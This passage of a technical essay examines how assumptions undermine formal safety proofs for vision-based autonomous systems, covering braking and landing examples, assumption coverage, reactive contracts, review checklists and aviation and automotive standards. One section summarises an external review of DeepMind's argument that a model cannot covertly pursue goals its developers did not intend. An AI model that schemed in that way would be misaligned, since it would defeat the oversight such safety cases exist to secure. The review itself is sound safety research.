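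The quadcopter lands only if this region fits inside the box. Otherwise it flies to another point and measures again. Individual measurements can therefore be poor, as long as the contract returns regions for them that don't fit inside the box. With the learned contract, the quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials. When the researchers replaced the contract with one that always returned a tiny region, so that the quadcopter acted on its first measurement, it failed in nine of ten.

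They report that the pad was outside the region in only 0.19% of test measurements. This number is a little puzzling, because they describe tests of about 300 measurements, in which a single miss would be 0.33%. The share was small in either case, but it was no longer small when they changed the camera buffer, which is the number of images the program stores before processing them. A larger buffer makes the images older, so the position estimates are worse while the quadcopter is moving.

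| Buffer size | Share of measurements outside the contract |
|---|---|
| 1 (used for training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

The camera, marker and room were the same throughout. A programmer who enlarged the buffer to avoid losing images could make the assumption fail more than fifty times as often without changing the perception program or the contract.

The bound estimated by Chou and colleagues also held, in that over 150 drives their simulated car never strayed further than predicted. They trained its perception network on 250,000 small images of a single kind of obstacle course. The images covered the whole region where the planner was allowed to send the car. It would be much harder to cover every road and every kind of weather this thoroughly.

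### Replacing the error bound with a model of the camera

The most recent measurements come from a system very similar to the braking car. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied an emergency-braking benchmark in which a network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle 20 times a second. On images held back from training, their three perception networks had average errors of 0.384 m, 0.383 m and 0.166 m. These averages are well below the 6.7 m error that the braking car tolerates at 20 m/s, but an average doesn't limit the largest error, and the images were simulated frames of 32 by 32 pixels.

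The researchers don't assume an error bound, so they don't need to know the largest error. They model the camera with another neural network, which produces the image the camera would see given the car's state and conditions such as the lighting. A verification tool then calculates limits on all the images this model can produce for a range of states and conditions, and uses them to calculate limits on the perception network's estimates, the braking commands and the car's movement. If none of the possible movements ends in a collision, the car is safe for that whole range.

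They divided all distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and applied the method to each.

| Images | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, older camera model | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new camera model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The tool finds collisions in 35% of the cells, but most of them have nothing to do with perception. Full braking in this benchmark is about 7.9 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop and will hit an obstacle 40 m away whatever the network outputs. By the stopping-distance formula, a collision is unavoidable in about 32% of all combinations of distance and speed. The tool also counts a whole cell as unsafe if it finds a single collision in it, which explains part of the remaining 3%. In the greyscale version, the car is therefore safe in nearly every situation where a collision can be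 avoided. The perception network in that version is clearly accurate enough for its proof, for every image that the camera model can produce.

How well the camera model matches a real camera is still an open question. Akinwande and colleagues compared the models' images with held-out simulated frames, using a structural similarity measure on which identical images score 1. The older greyscale model scored 0.449 and the new colour model 0.823. The complete set of results depends on the greyscale model, which is the less faithful of the two. For the colour model, the tool has yet to analyse 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and the researchers estimate that the whole job will take about 3,600 GPU hours. They have no formal guarantee for either model and have not yet trained one on images from a real camera.

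The method also works least well for the most accurate network. In about ten hours of computing, the tool proved 120 cells safe with the network whose average error is 0.384 m, but only 10 with the network whose average error is 0.166 m. The latter has about 18 times as many parameters and a structure that is harder to analyse.

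## What is a proof worth when its assumption holds only part of the time?

Several of the perception systems in the studies above stayed inside their bounds on most reports but not on all, so the safety theorem applied to some runs and not to others. Designers of fault-tolerant computers have long had the same problem, because their proofs assume that only a few computers fail, and only in certain ways. In 1992 Powell proposed a measure for it called assumption coverage, which is the probability that an assumption X holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates the formula as

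P(S) = P(S | X) × P(X) + ε.

S is the event that the system has the required property, for example that the car completes a mission without a collision. The remainder ε is the probability that X fails and S still occurs, or P(S | not X) × P(not X).

### The floor under a proof

A proof from X gives no information about missions in which X fails. As far as the proof goes, ε could be anything between 0 and 1 − P(X). Setting it to 0 gives a floor:

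P(S) ≥ P(S | X) × P(X).

In an ordinary proof, P(S | X) is 1, so the floor is the coverage. If the assumptions contradict one another, the coverage is 0 and so is the floor.

Powell calls coverage an upper bound on dependability, which seems to contradict the view that it is a lower bound. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, also writes that coverage limits the dependability of a perfect fault-tolerant system. The two views are consistent if every violation of the assumption counts as a failure. The real system may be more dependable than that, but an engineer can't use the proof to claim so.

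Suppose an engineer has to choose between two braking systems with different proofs.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of safety when the assumption holds | 100% | 99% |
| Share of missions in which the assumption holds | 95% | 99.9% |
| Floor | 95% | 98.9% |
| Highest possible probability of safety | 100% | 99.0% |

System 1 has the perfect proof but the lower guaranteed level of safety. It would still be safer than System 2 if it avoided a collision in more than about four fifths of the missions in which its assumption fails, and someone would have to test it to find out.

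Powell also shows that if X implies Y, then P(Y) ≥ P(X), because every mission that satisfies X also satisfies Y. Proving the same property of the same system from a weaker assumption therefore never reduces the lower bound on the probability that the property holds. If a proof doesn't need the full strength of its assumption, weakening the assumption can raise that bound without changing the system.

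### When a weaker assumption needs a different machine

The ordering result applies only to assumptions about the same system. A weaker assumption often forces the designer to build a different system, and then either assumption could rank higher.

Powell's example is a group of computers that back one another up. If they fail only by crashing, k + 1 computers can tolerate k failures, because one working computer is enough. If they may fail in any way, including by sending different wrong messages to different recipients, tolerating k failures takes 3k + 1 computers. Suppose each computer fails once in five years on average, failures are independent and a mission lasts ten hours. The table gives the expected number of system failures per billion missions, counting any failure outside the assumption as a system failure.

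| Design | 99% of failures are crashes | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 computers, tolerate 1 crash | 4,600 | 510 | 98 |
| 3 computers, tolerate 2 crashes | 6,800 | 680 | 68 |
| 4 computers, tolerate 1 failure of any kind | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| 7 computers, tolerate 2 failures of any kind | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the 99% column, adding a third computer makes the crash-only design worse, because that machine might also fail in a way the proof doesn't cover. In the 99.99% column, the crash-only design with two computers does better than the four-computer design that allows any kind of failure, because the larger design has more computers that can fail. Powell therefore warns that a permissive model has higher coverage but not necessarily higher dependability.

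The choice between the two-computer and four-computer designs depends on what share of failures are silent, which has to be measured. Kopetz reports rough results from experiments in which researchers deliberately injected faults. Without an error detector, about 50 failures were silent for every one that was not. With a local guardian, a device that checks the timing of messages, the ratio was about 1,000 to 1, which corresponds to the 99.9% column. The two designs are too close in that column for an order-of-magnitude estimate to decide between them, and these ratios cover only the timing of messages.

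### Why coverage has to be per mission

The safety theorem for the braking car requires perception error to stay within b metres at every moment of the drive. The relevant coverage is therefore the share of drives without a violation. Perception tests usually give the share of individual images or reports without a violation, as the conformance figures for landing and drone racing did. Converting between the two requires knowing how the errors cluster.

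Suppose the car receives 20 reports a second, or one per metre at 20 m/s, and 100 reports during its approach to an obstacle. One report in a hundred is so far off that the car wouldn't brake on it, and the others are exact. The car receives at least six reports while crossing its 6.7 m margin and needs only one of them to be good, so safety requires only the assumption "never six bad reports in a row", which is much weaker than "no bad report".

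| How the 1% of bad reports occur | Approaches with no bad report | Approaches without six bad reports in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 37% | all but about one in ten billion |
| All in one approach out of a hundred | 99% | 99% |

At the same error rate of 1% per report, weakening the assumption turns a nearly useless proof into an excellent one if errors are independent, but doesn't help if rain spoils a whole approach at a time.

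Simulations support the emphasis on runs of errors. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle with imperfect detection. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. *The missing link* (2021) presents a safety case in which the hazards are sequences of errors. For example, repeatedly misplacing an oncoming car can lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. Because the perception component processes single frames, the safety case has to include an explicit expression that bounds the probability of the sequence using the probabilities of its frames. This expression can differ from one driving condition to another.

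Another way to get a figure per mission is to limit the probability of failure at each step. If an assumption may fail in at most a share α of missions with T steps, a failure probability of at most α/T at each step is enough. This works however the errors cluster, but 95% coverage over 1,000 steps requires 99.995% at each step. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* avoids this per-step requirement by treating a whole recorded run as one sample and using the largest error in it. With a single region of states, its formula can give a 95% bound from as few as 19 runs, where the step-by-step method would need 19,999. The paper then proves that the vehicle stays in the computed set with at least the probability that the bound holds for the whole run. This is the same floor as before, but with a coverage estimated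 from data. It applies to new runs that come from the same distribution of starting states and errors.

### Estimating coverage and what lies outside it

Designers often estimate coverage by judging from experience that a certain failure can't happen. According to Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a typical designer halfway through a career has spent less than 5,000 hours hands-on with real systems, whereas requirements allow only one failure in 10 million to 1 billion hours. Even 5,000 hours without a failure would only rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates higher than about one in 1,700 hours.

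Driscoll's main example is a Space Shuttle that was loading fuel in May 2008 when its four control computers began to disagree, until no two agreed. All four were working, but a diode in a box that sent them messages had cracked and was acting as a capacitor. This made the signal too weak for some receivers and strong enough for others. Few lists of possible failures include one type of component acting as another.

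In *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004) replaced such judgement with a calculation for SPIDER, the NASA bus Pike worked on. They modelled 12,600 possible configurations to find how likely it was that the number of faults would exceed the proof's limit within an hour. Because that probability depends on the configuration, the same proof can be worth much more on one aircraft than on another.

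Claiming more than the lower bound also requires an estimate of the remainder ε. A perception error often does no harm because nothing is in the way. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) multiplies the probability of driving in each of three speed ranges by the probability of a potentially dangerous situation at that speed. The products add up to about 0.2, so about one severe perception error in five can lead to a vehicle failure. This calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds, which the paper acknowledges may not quite hold.

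When perception failures are rare, ε matters much less than the other term. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found this in simulated missions, where the accident risk depended mostly on how often the driving policy failed after perception had detected the hazard correctly and in time. Improving coverage would have reduced that risk only slightly.

### The case for demanding assumptions

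None of this makes a strong assumption a mistake in itself. Engineers have at least three good reasons to write one.

An assumption can be a requirement on a supplier. If the braking proof assumes b = 5 m, the integrator can put 5 m into the perception supplier's contract. Low coverage today is then no objection to the assumption, because the part may not exist yet. This defence holds if the supplier can test the finished part against the 5 m figure, per mission, and if the integrator then replaces the hoped-for coverage with the measured one. It fails for a requirement such as b = 0. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, observe that if a proof allows no measurement noise, a monitor that checks its assumptions on a real system will raise an alarm almost all the time.

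A strong assumption can also be a first step. Ruchkin and colleagues began with simple models that they could verify, then extended them gradually while keeping them verifiable. Algorithms can also find a starting assumption. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann that takes a specification no controller can meet and computes an assumption, as weak as possible, under which some controller can meet it. The assumption lists what would have to be true of the controller's surroundings. This is useful if an engineer then checks the list, but putting the proof into the safety case without that check would be quite misleading.

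An assumption can also state honestly where the system may be used.

 

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of deviations from the expected environment under which a property still holds, and shows how to calculate it. Engineers can then publish this limit and use it to compare two designs.

A limit on operating conditions protects people only if something keeps the system within it. Suppose it rains on 5% of missions and the braking proof assumes dry weather. A rain sensor cancels 90% of the wet missions and 2% of the dry ones. It then cancels 6.4% of all missions, and the assumption holds in 99.5% of the rest, up from 95% without the sensor. This raises the lower bound on safety more than most work on the network would. But a check before departure doesn't help if the rain starts during the drive, so the car also needs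 a safe way to respond to a wet road.

The hardest practice to judge is removing difficult conditions until the proof succeeds. Li and colleagues did this with lighting conditions for their landing system. Ruchkin and colleagues divide the starting states and model parameters into small boxes, try to verify each one, and use the union of the verified boxes as the assumption. Such a procedure can hardly fail to produce a proof, since in the worst case it removes every condition and the proof is vacuous.

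Suppose ten kinds of weather are equally common and the proof works for seven. A car that drives only in those seven can be called "safe in all approved conditions", while for a car that drives in all ten, the proof guarantees safety on at least 70% of missions. Excluding the other three kinds of weather does not make the car safer in them. It is a sound way to find the car's operating limits, provided that the engineers report the share of missions they excluded and that the car can recognise the excluded conditions.

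### Contracts that still bind after an assumption fails

*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) states that environment assumptions "will inevitably be violated in the real world". Once an assumption is violated, an ordinary contract permits any behavior. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an air traffic system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system may stop serving all of them and still meet its specification, even though it could have made one plane wait. Kopetz asks designers to include a "never-give-up" strategy that takes over after events outside the assumptions, such as a disturbance that stops all communication and several computers at once.

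In *Contracts of Reactivity*, Phan-Minh and Murray (2019) put such plans into the contract. Their example is a car park run by robot valets. If one car runs out of fuel, its valet can't perform as assumed, and the contract no longer obliges any of the other valets to do their work. The promised waiting time must also allow for the slowest valet the assumption permits, so it is longer than necessary when the valets are faster. In *Contract-based Design*, Phan-Minh (2021) says that a major drawback of the assume-guarantee approach is that a contract can become void in this way.

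A reactive contract has four parts: a set of assumptions, a set of guarantees, the sequences in which the assumptions may change during operation, and the permitted reactions, which pair each assumption in a sequence with a guarantee. When one assumption stops holding and another begins to hold, the system must immediately switch to the guarantee paired with the new assumption. The braking car might have the following pairs.

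| Current assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| dry, p within 5 m of d | speed at most 20 m/s, no collision |
| rain, p within 12 m of d | speed at most 18 m/s, no collision |

A car that travels at 18 m/s and brakes at a perceived distance of 40 m can tolerate errors of up to 13 m, so both rows are achievable once the car is at the right speed. The switch is harder because slowing from 20 to 18 m/s takes a third of a second, so no controller can meet the new speed limit at once. The contract has to allow for that interval, and the engineer has to prove that the car is safe during it.

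Phan-Minh and Murray tried the method on a simulation of two robots that move crates between three islands, where bridges and the buttons that operate one of them may break. They listed 72 situations and seven goals, and used the synthesis tool slugs to test which goals were achievable in which situations. This took about 40 minutes on a laptop and reduced the 72 situations to nine that mattered. The robots can also use the result to prepare before anything breaks. To guard against the failure of one button, the computed strategy never has both robots on the home island at the same time, and it can still achieve all seven goals.

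Under this method, the contract still permits anything if the assumptions change in a sequence it doesn't list. The system also has to recognise which assumption now holds, so Phan-Minh and Murray require that the first observation under each assumption distinguish it from the others. A rain sensor might provide such an observation, but a network whose output is 9 m off gives no sign of the error. Ruchkin and colleagues combined two monitors of assumptions in each of two case studies. The product of the monitors' outputs ranked a safe run above an unsafe one about 78% of the time for a car climbing a hill and 82% for an underwater vehicle. That was better than either monitor alone, but it would leave many violations unnoticed.

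### Small violations and small consequences

Other researchers want the damage to the guarantee to grow with the violation of the assumption, without having to list cases. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, use a logic with five truth values. The value of the assumption "p always holds" depends on whether p holds at every step, at all but finitely many steps, at infinitely many, at least once, or never. The specification "if p always holds, q always holds" is fully satisfied only if q does at least as well on this scale as p. They also synthesise controllers that detect when the environment is milder than the worst case and then aim for a higher truth value. This synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like ordinary synthesis from temporal logic.

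The scale suits a system that can recover, such as the air traffic system that makes one plane wait, but it is a poor fit for collisions. If perception fails once, p holds at all but finitely many steps, and q may then also fail a finite number of times. If q is "no collision", the guarantee would therefore allow a crash after one wrong perception report. The same applies to the controllers in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012), which ensure that finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees.

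When harm is irreversible, it is better for the whole guarantee to hold despite a limited number of assumption violations. Ehlers and Raman check which assumptions can be violated in this way. Their specification for a delivery robot assumes that its position changes as commanded, and the analysis confirmed that the robot could still avoid obstacles and make its deliveries despite one violation in either direction. An extension called k-resilience allows up to k violations between periods long enough for the system to recover. The braking car that survives five bad reports in a row is a simple case.

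Beyond that limit, how severely a system fails depends on its physics. The braking car can tolerate an overestimate of 6.7 m in the perceived distance. If perception overestimates the distance by 7 m, the car hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. An 8 m overestimate raises the impact speed to 4 m/s, and a 10 m overestimate raises it to 6.3 m/s. The speed rises with the square root of the error beyond the limit, so each extra centimetre of error adds the most speed just past the limit.

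## How can a reviewer tell a meaningful proof from an empty one?

When a tool reports that the braking car is proved safe, a reviewer can't tell from that result whether the proof allowed a perception error of 6 m or 0.1 m, or whether the car ever braked. The reviewer has to ask for documents and tool outputs that show such details. The checks below start with reading, move on to tool runs, and end with measurements because those usually take the most effort.

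| Step | Ask for | Stop the review if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assumptions | one list of every assumption in the contracts, the model and the tool | the proof uses an assumption that the list omits |
| 2. Discharge | the guarantee, test report or other evidence behind each assumption | an entry is blank, or its evidence supports a different statement |
| 3. Witness | one run that satisfies all the assumptions and in which the car brakes to a halt | no such run exists |
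| 4. Proving "false" | the log of an attempt to derive "false" from the assumptions, with its time limit | the attempt succeeded |
| 5. Realizability | a result for every lowest-level contract | a contract is unrealizable |
| 6. Well-separation | a result for every specification from which a tool synthesised a controller | the check fails and nobody has examined the controller itself |
| 7. Slack | the assumed value of every numerical bound, and the largest value for which the proof succeeds | the largest value is missing or physically absurd |
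| 8. Measurement | the measured errors, with sample size, conditions and date | there are no data, or they come from another version or other conditions |

A complete witness in step 3 rules out a contradiction, but a failed attempt in step 4 doesn't. Step 4 is therefore mainly useful when a solver can produce only the first few seconds of a run, or when the axioms cover all times at once. If step 5 ends in "unknown", the developer can build a simple component and prove that it meets the contract.

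### Assumptions that belong to no component

The list in step 1 is hard to complete because some assumptions come from the methods of analysis. *Eliminating Inter-Domain Vulnerabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ruchkin, Rao and colleagues, 2015) describes a self-driving car that has to brake behind another car. It measures the distance with a laser and receives the other car's position by radio. The reliability analysis covers which sensors may fail, but assumes that the working ones deliver trustworthy data. The control analysis assumes that at least half the sensors are trustworthy and that the set of sensors never changes. In fog the laser stops working, and the car has to rely on a radio link that an attacker can reach from outside.

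Both analyses can be correct under their own assumptions and still leave the car open to attack. The researchers propose a contract for each analysis, listing its inputs, outputs, assumptions and guarantees, so that a tool can detect when one analysis breaks another's assumption. The contracts can include probabilistic assumptions, but the checking algorithm covers only deterministic ones.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar problem in an argument that was not a formal proof. Six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument didn't include a model of the system, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether it covered the language model alone or also its tools and memory. It applied to "internal deployment",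 which could mean use by a few teams or by a company of about 185,000 people. The reviewers recommend obtaining the developer's models of both the system and its environment. They also want to know how long a safety case stays valid and what observation would invalidate it.

For step 2, the SPIDER bus is a useful precedent. According to NASA, laboratory tests confirmed the assumptions in its design and proofs. NASA also says the proofs don't guarantee recovery from a massive upset, although the attached processors can restart once the bus has recovered. A reviewer would still want to know which conditions the tests covered, since tests can confirm an assumption only for similar conditions.

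### A defective braking proof and its repair

Suppose a reviewer receives a proof with the original braking contracts and two changes. The camera's data sheet gives a working range of 50 to 200 m, so an engineer added the assumption that p never falls below 50 m. The error bound b is 0.1 m, a placeholder that nobody replaced. The controller brakes when p reaches 40 m, so under these assumptions it never brakes.

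The proof succeeds without using the controller. If p is at least 50 m and within 0.1 m of the true distance d, then d is at least 49.9 m, so the car can't have hit anything.

The repaired proof drops the 50 m assumption and adds two delays. Perception reports 20 times a second, so the car can travel 1 m between reports. Braking starts 0.1 s after a report, which adds another 2 m. To make room for this, the controller now brakes when p reaches 45 m. The largest error that the car can tolerate is therefore

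45 − 33.3 − 1 − 2 = 8.7 m.

The new contract limits the error to 6 m in dry daylight, and only until braking starts. The controller keeps braking however p changes afterwards, so it no longer matters that hard braking tilts the camera. The test results in the last row are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Step | Defective proof | Repaired proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assumptions | list omits instant braking, continuous reports and a level camera | list includes both delays and the limit to dry daylight |
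| 2. Discharge | data sheet for p ≥ 50 m; nothing for b = 0.1 m | a guarantee, a test report or a limit on use for every entry |
| 3. Witness | the assumptions are consistent, but no run includes braking | full braking starts at 36 m and the car stops 2.7 m short |
| 4. Proving "false" | attempt fails | attempt fails |
| 5. Realizability | all contracts realizable | all contracts realizable |
| 6. Well-separation | not needed, as an engineer wrote the braking rule | not needed |
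| 7. Slack | proof succeeds for any b below 50 m | limit of 8.7 m, so 2.7 m of slack |
| 8. Measurement | no data | largest error 5.4 m in 300 approaches in dry daylight, with the current network and camera settings, last month |

A careful reader could reject the defective proof at step 2. The data sheet gives the distances at which the camera works, which is no reason to believe the obstacle will stay at those distances. But the entry cites a real document, so a hurried reader might accept it.

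Step 3 doesn't depend on such care, as long as the reviewer asks for a run with braking. If the reviewer asks only for a run that satisfies the assumptions, the solver can return one in which the planner slows the car to a stop 60 m from the obstacle. Once the reviewer adds the condition that p falls to 40 m, the solver reports that no such run exists.

The defective proof passes steps 4 and 5. Its assumptions are consistent, and its contracts are realizable because a controller that brakes immediately stops 66.7 m from the obstacle. The perception contract also passes, because the realizability check accepts error bounds that no real network could meet.

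Step 7 also exposes the 50 m assumption. A car that needs 33.3 m to stop can't be safe with a perception error of 49 m, so a proof that still holds with that error doesn't depend on perception. A reviewer who calculated the limit by hand from the stopping distance would miss this. They would get a limit of 6.7 m and a slack of 6.6 m, which looks excellent, but a made-up bound can produce any amount of slack if it is small enough.

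No tool can detect that 0.1 m is wrong, because the value is possible. The blank entry in step 2 shows that nobody has given evidence for it, and only the measurements in step 8 show what the network does. The tools can't detect the camera's tilt either, because the model leaves out the suspension.

The repaired proof is meaningful, but it doesn't justify putting the car on the road. If 300 independent approaches include no violation, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the bound fails in at most about 1% of approaches like those. Showing with the same confidence that it fails in at most one in a million would take about three million approaches without a violation. The tests also don't cover worn brakes or rain that starts during a drive.

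### What the standards require

For aircraft software, the relevant document is RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333), published in 2011 and still the current edition. Brown, Delseny and colleagues (2010) described the guidance in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* while their group was drafting it. Under that draft, developers should describe and justify all assumptions related to each formal analysis, such as those about the target computer and the limits of data ranges. They must deal with any inconsistent formal statements before further analysis. Where a proof replaces some of the testing, they should also verify its assumptions about the software system.

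These demands correspond to steps 1, 2 and 4. The draft covers realizability less well. Its requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and its statements must not conflict, but a developer who tests for conflicts with a single satisfiability query could still approve an unrealizable contract.

The draft also calls for developers to show that each formal requirement is a "conservative representation" of the informal one. The infusion pump's formal contract was conservative in this sense because it was stricter than the English requirement, but the extra strictness made it unrealizable.

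The wording that Brown and colleagues report sets no standard for how much evidence counts as a justification. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* gives developers and certifiers examples of what acceptable evidence might look like. It applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system, but is not presented as a complete certification effort. Neural networks raise further difficulties. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European aviation regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated how formal methods could help assure these networks.

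For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. On the rainy evening, for example, the network runs as designed, but its design can't cope with the rain. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument backed by evidence. Neither document sets a general limit on perception error, so the developer has to defend the 6 m in the braking contract.

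UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, first published by UL in 2020. According to UL, an assessment focuses on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. The standard requires certain items, such as a hazard log, but doesn't prescribe an overall design process. Its requirements are meant to be necessary but may not be sufficient.

UL 4600 also extends the review beyond the day of approval by using safety performance indicators, which are field measurements that can show whether the assumptions in the safety case are still true. The third edition, released in March 2023, defines one preferred form of indicator more precisely. For the braking car, an indicator could be the share of approaches in which p was off by more than 6 m before braking started. The car could calculate this after each stop by measuring the remaining gap and working out the earlier distances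 from the wheel rotations.

### How well people find bad specifications

All these documents leave justification to human judgement, so it matters how good that judgement is. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on specifications for robots playing capture the flag. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. The last case is equivalent to contradictory assumptions.

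On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. The researchers suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference, though participants preferred it.

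The game was new to everyone and most participants came from the general public, so the researchers don't apply the 45% to real validation work. The bias towards approval is probably more general, because they found a similar pattern in data from an earlier study of students and researchers who knew temporal logic.

They suggest showing people example runs alongside a specification. A witness is such an example, but a reviewer might be satisfied too early after seeing one successful stop, so it would help to ask for failures as well. The developer could remove one assumption at a time and have the tool print any collision that becomes possible. In the defective braking proof, removing the assumption that p stays above 50 m produces no collision, because the 40 m rule is safe in that model with an error of 0.1 m. The proof doesn't need the assumption, so the developer can delete it.

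Reviewers of written safety arguments also miss a lot. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two members of the team independently reviewed the same three safety cases. In a case for flying aircraft closer together vertically, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same, partly because one of them stopped marking repeats of an inference. In a case for a nuclear waste repository, one reviewer reported three problems and later withdrew one, while the other reported none.

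Both did catch an important error in a case for European airspace. The error was to conclude that the whole airspace is safe if each region is safe, without considering what happens when an aircraft passes from one controller to the next. In assume-guarantee terms, nobody had shown that one region's guarantees met its neighbour's assumptions.

The resulting checklist has 33 fallacies. One of them, oversimplification, means citing results from a model without showing that the model matches the system, as happened with the braking car model that left out the suspension. Greenwell and colleagues left out formal fallacies because a machine can check purely deductive arguments. This is reasonable for invalid steps, but a machine will accept an empty proof because all its steps are valid.

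Neither study gave people an assume-guarantee proof, so neither measured how often reviewers miss a contradictory or unrealistic assumption in one. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that people who write safety arguments may expect reviewers outside the development team to know the system as well as its developers do, which they rarely can. Reviewers who have to piece the argument together from the documents may comment mainly on its presentation.

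### Arguments that record their assumptions

A safety case can make the reviewer's job easier by stating each assumption separately. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to diagram these arguments, has a separate symbol for assumptions. Newer approaches also record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the braking car, one defeater would be "the 0.1 m bound has no test report". Assurance 2.0, the method behind the review of DeepMind's argument, aims for a case in which no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. It also calls for side warrants, which explain why the evidence or subclaims are enough to support a claim.

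In the DeepMind review, for example, the reviewers found missing side warrants and unresolved defeaters. They also challenged DeepMind's stated premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither formal threat modelling nor worked examples. They offered two counterexamples, the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

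Knight Capital is the weaker counterexample because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for a severe financial loss. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate, hidden harm. They still show that ordinary controls can let a very damaging change through, and the reviewers could test the premise because it was stated explicitly.

The review of a single argument took about four person-months. Part of that time went into confirmation theory, a way of scoring how strongly evidence supports a claim. The two people who tried it said they examined the evidence more carefully as a result, but found its outputs "not directly useful".

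Critics also doubt safety cases more generally. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write one without confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, observe that proponents have defended safety cases with theories of argument and plausible, common-sense reasoning. That is weaker support than a trial showing that they make systems safer.

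One response to confirmation bias is to search deliberately for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts published examples into seven broad categories that reviewers can use as a checklist. Examples were hard to find because many papers that presented parts of a safety case didn't mention defeaters.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 defeaters that language models wrote for the safety cases of an adaptive cruise control and of the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers gave each part of a defeater 0 points if it was missing, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. For example, "the camera may be inaccurate" is generic because it applies to every car with a camera, while "nobody has measured the error in rain" is specific enough for the developer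 to know which test to run.
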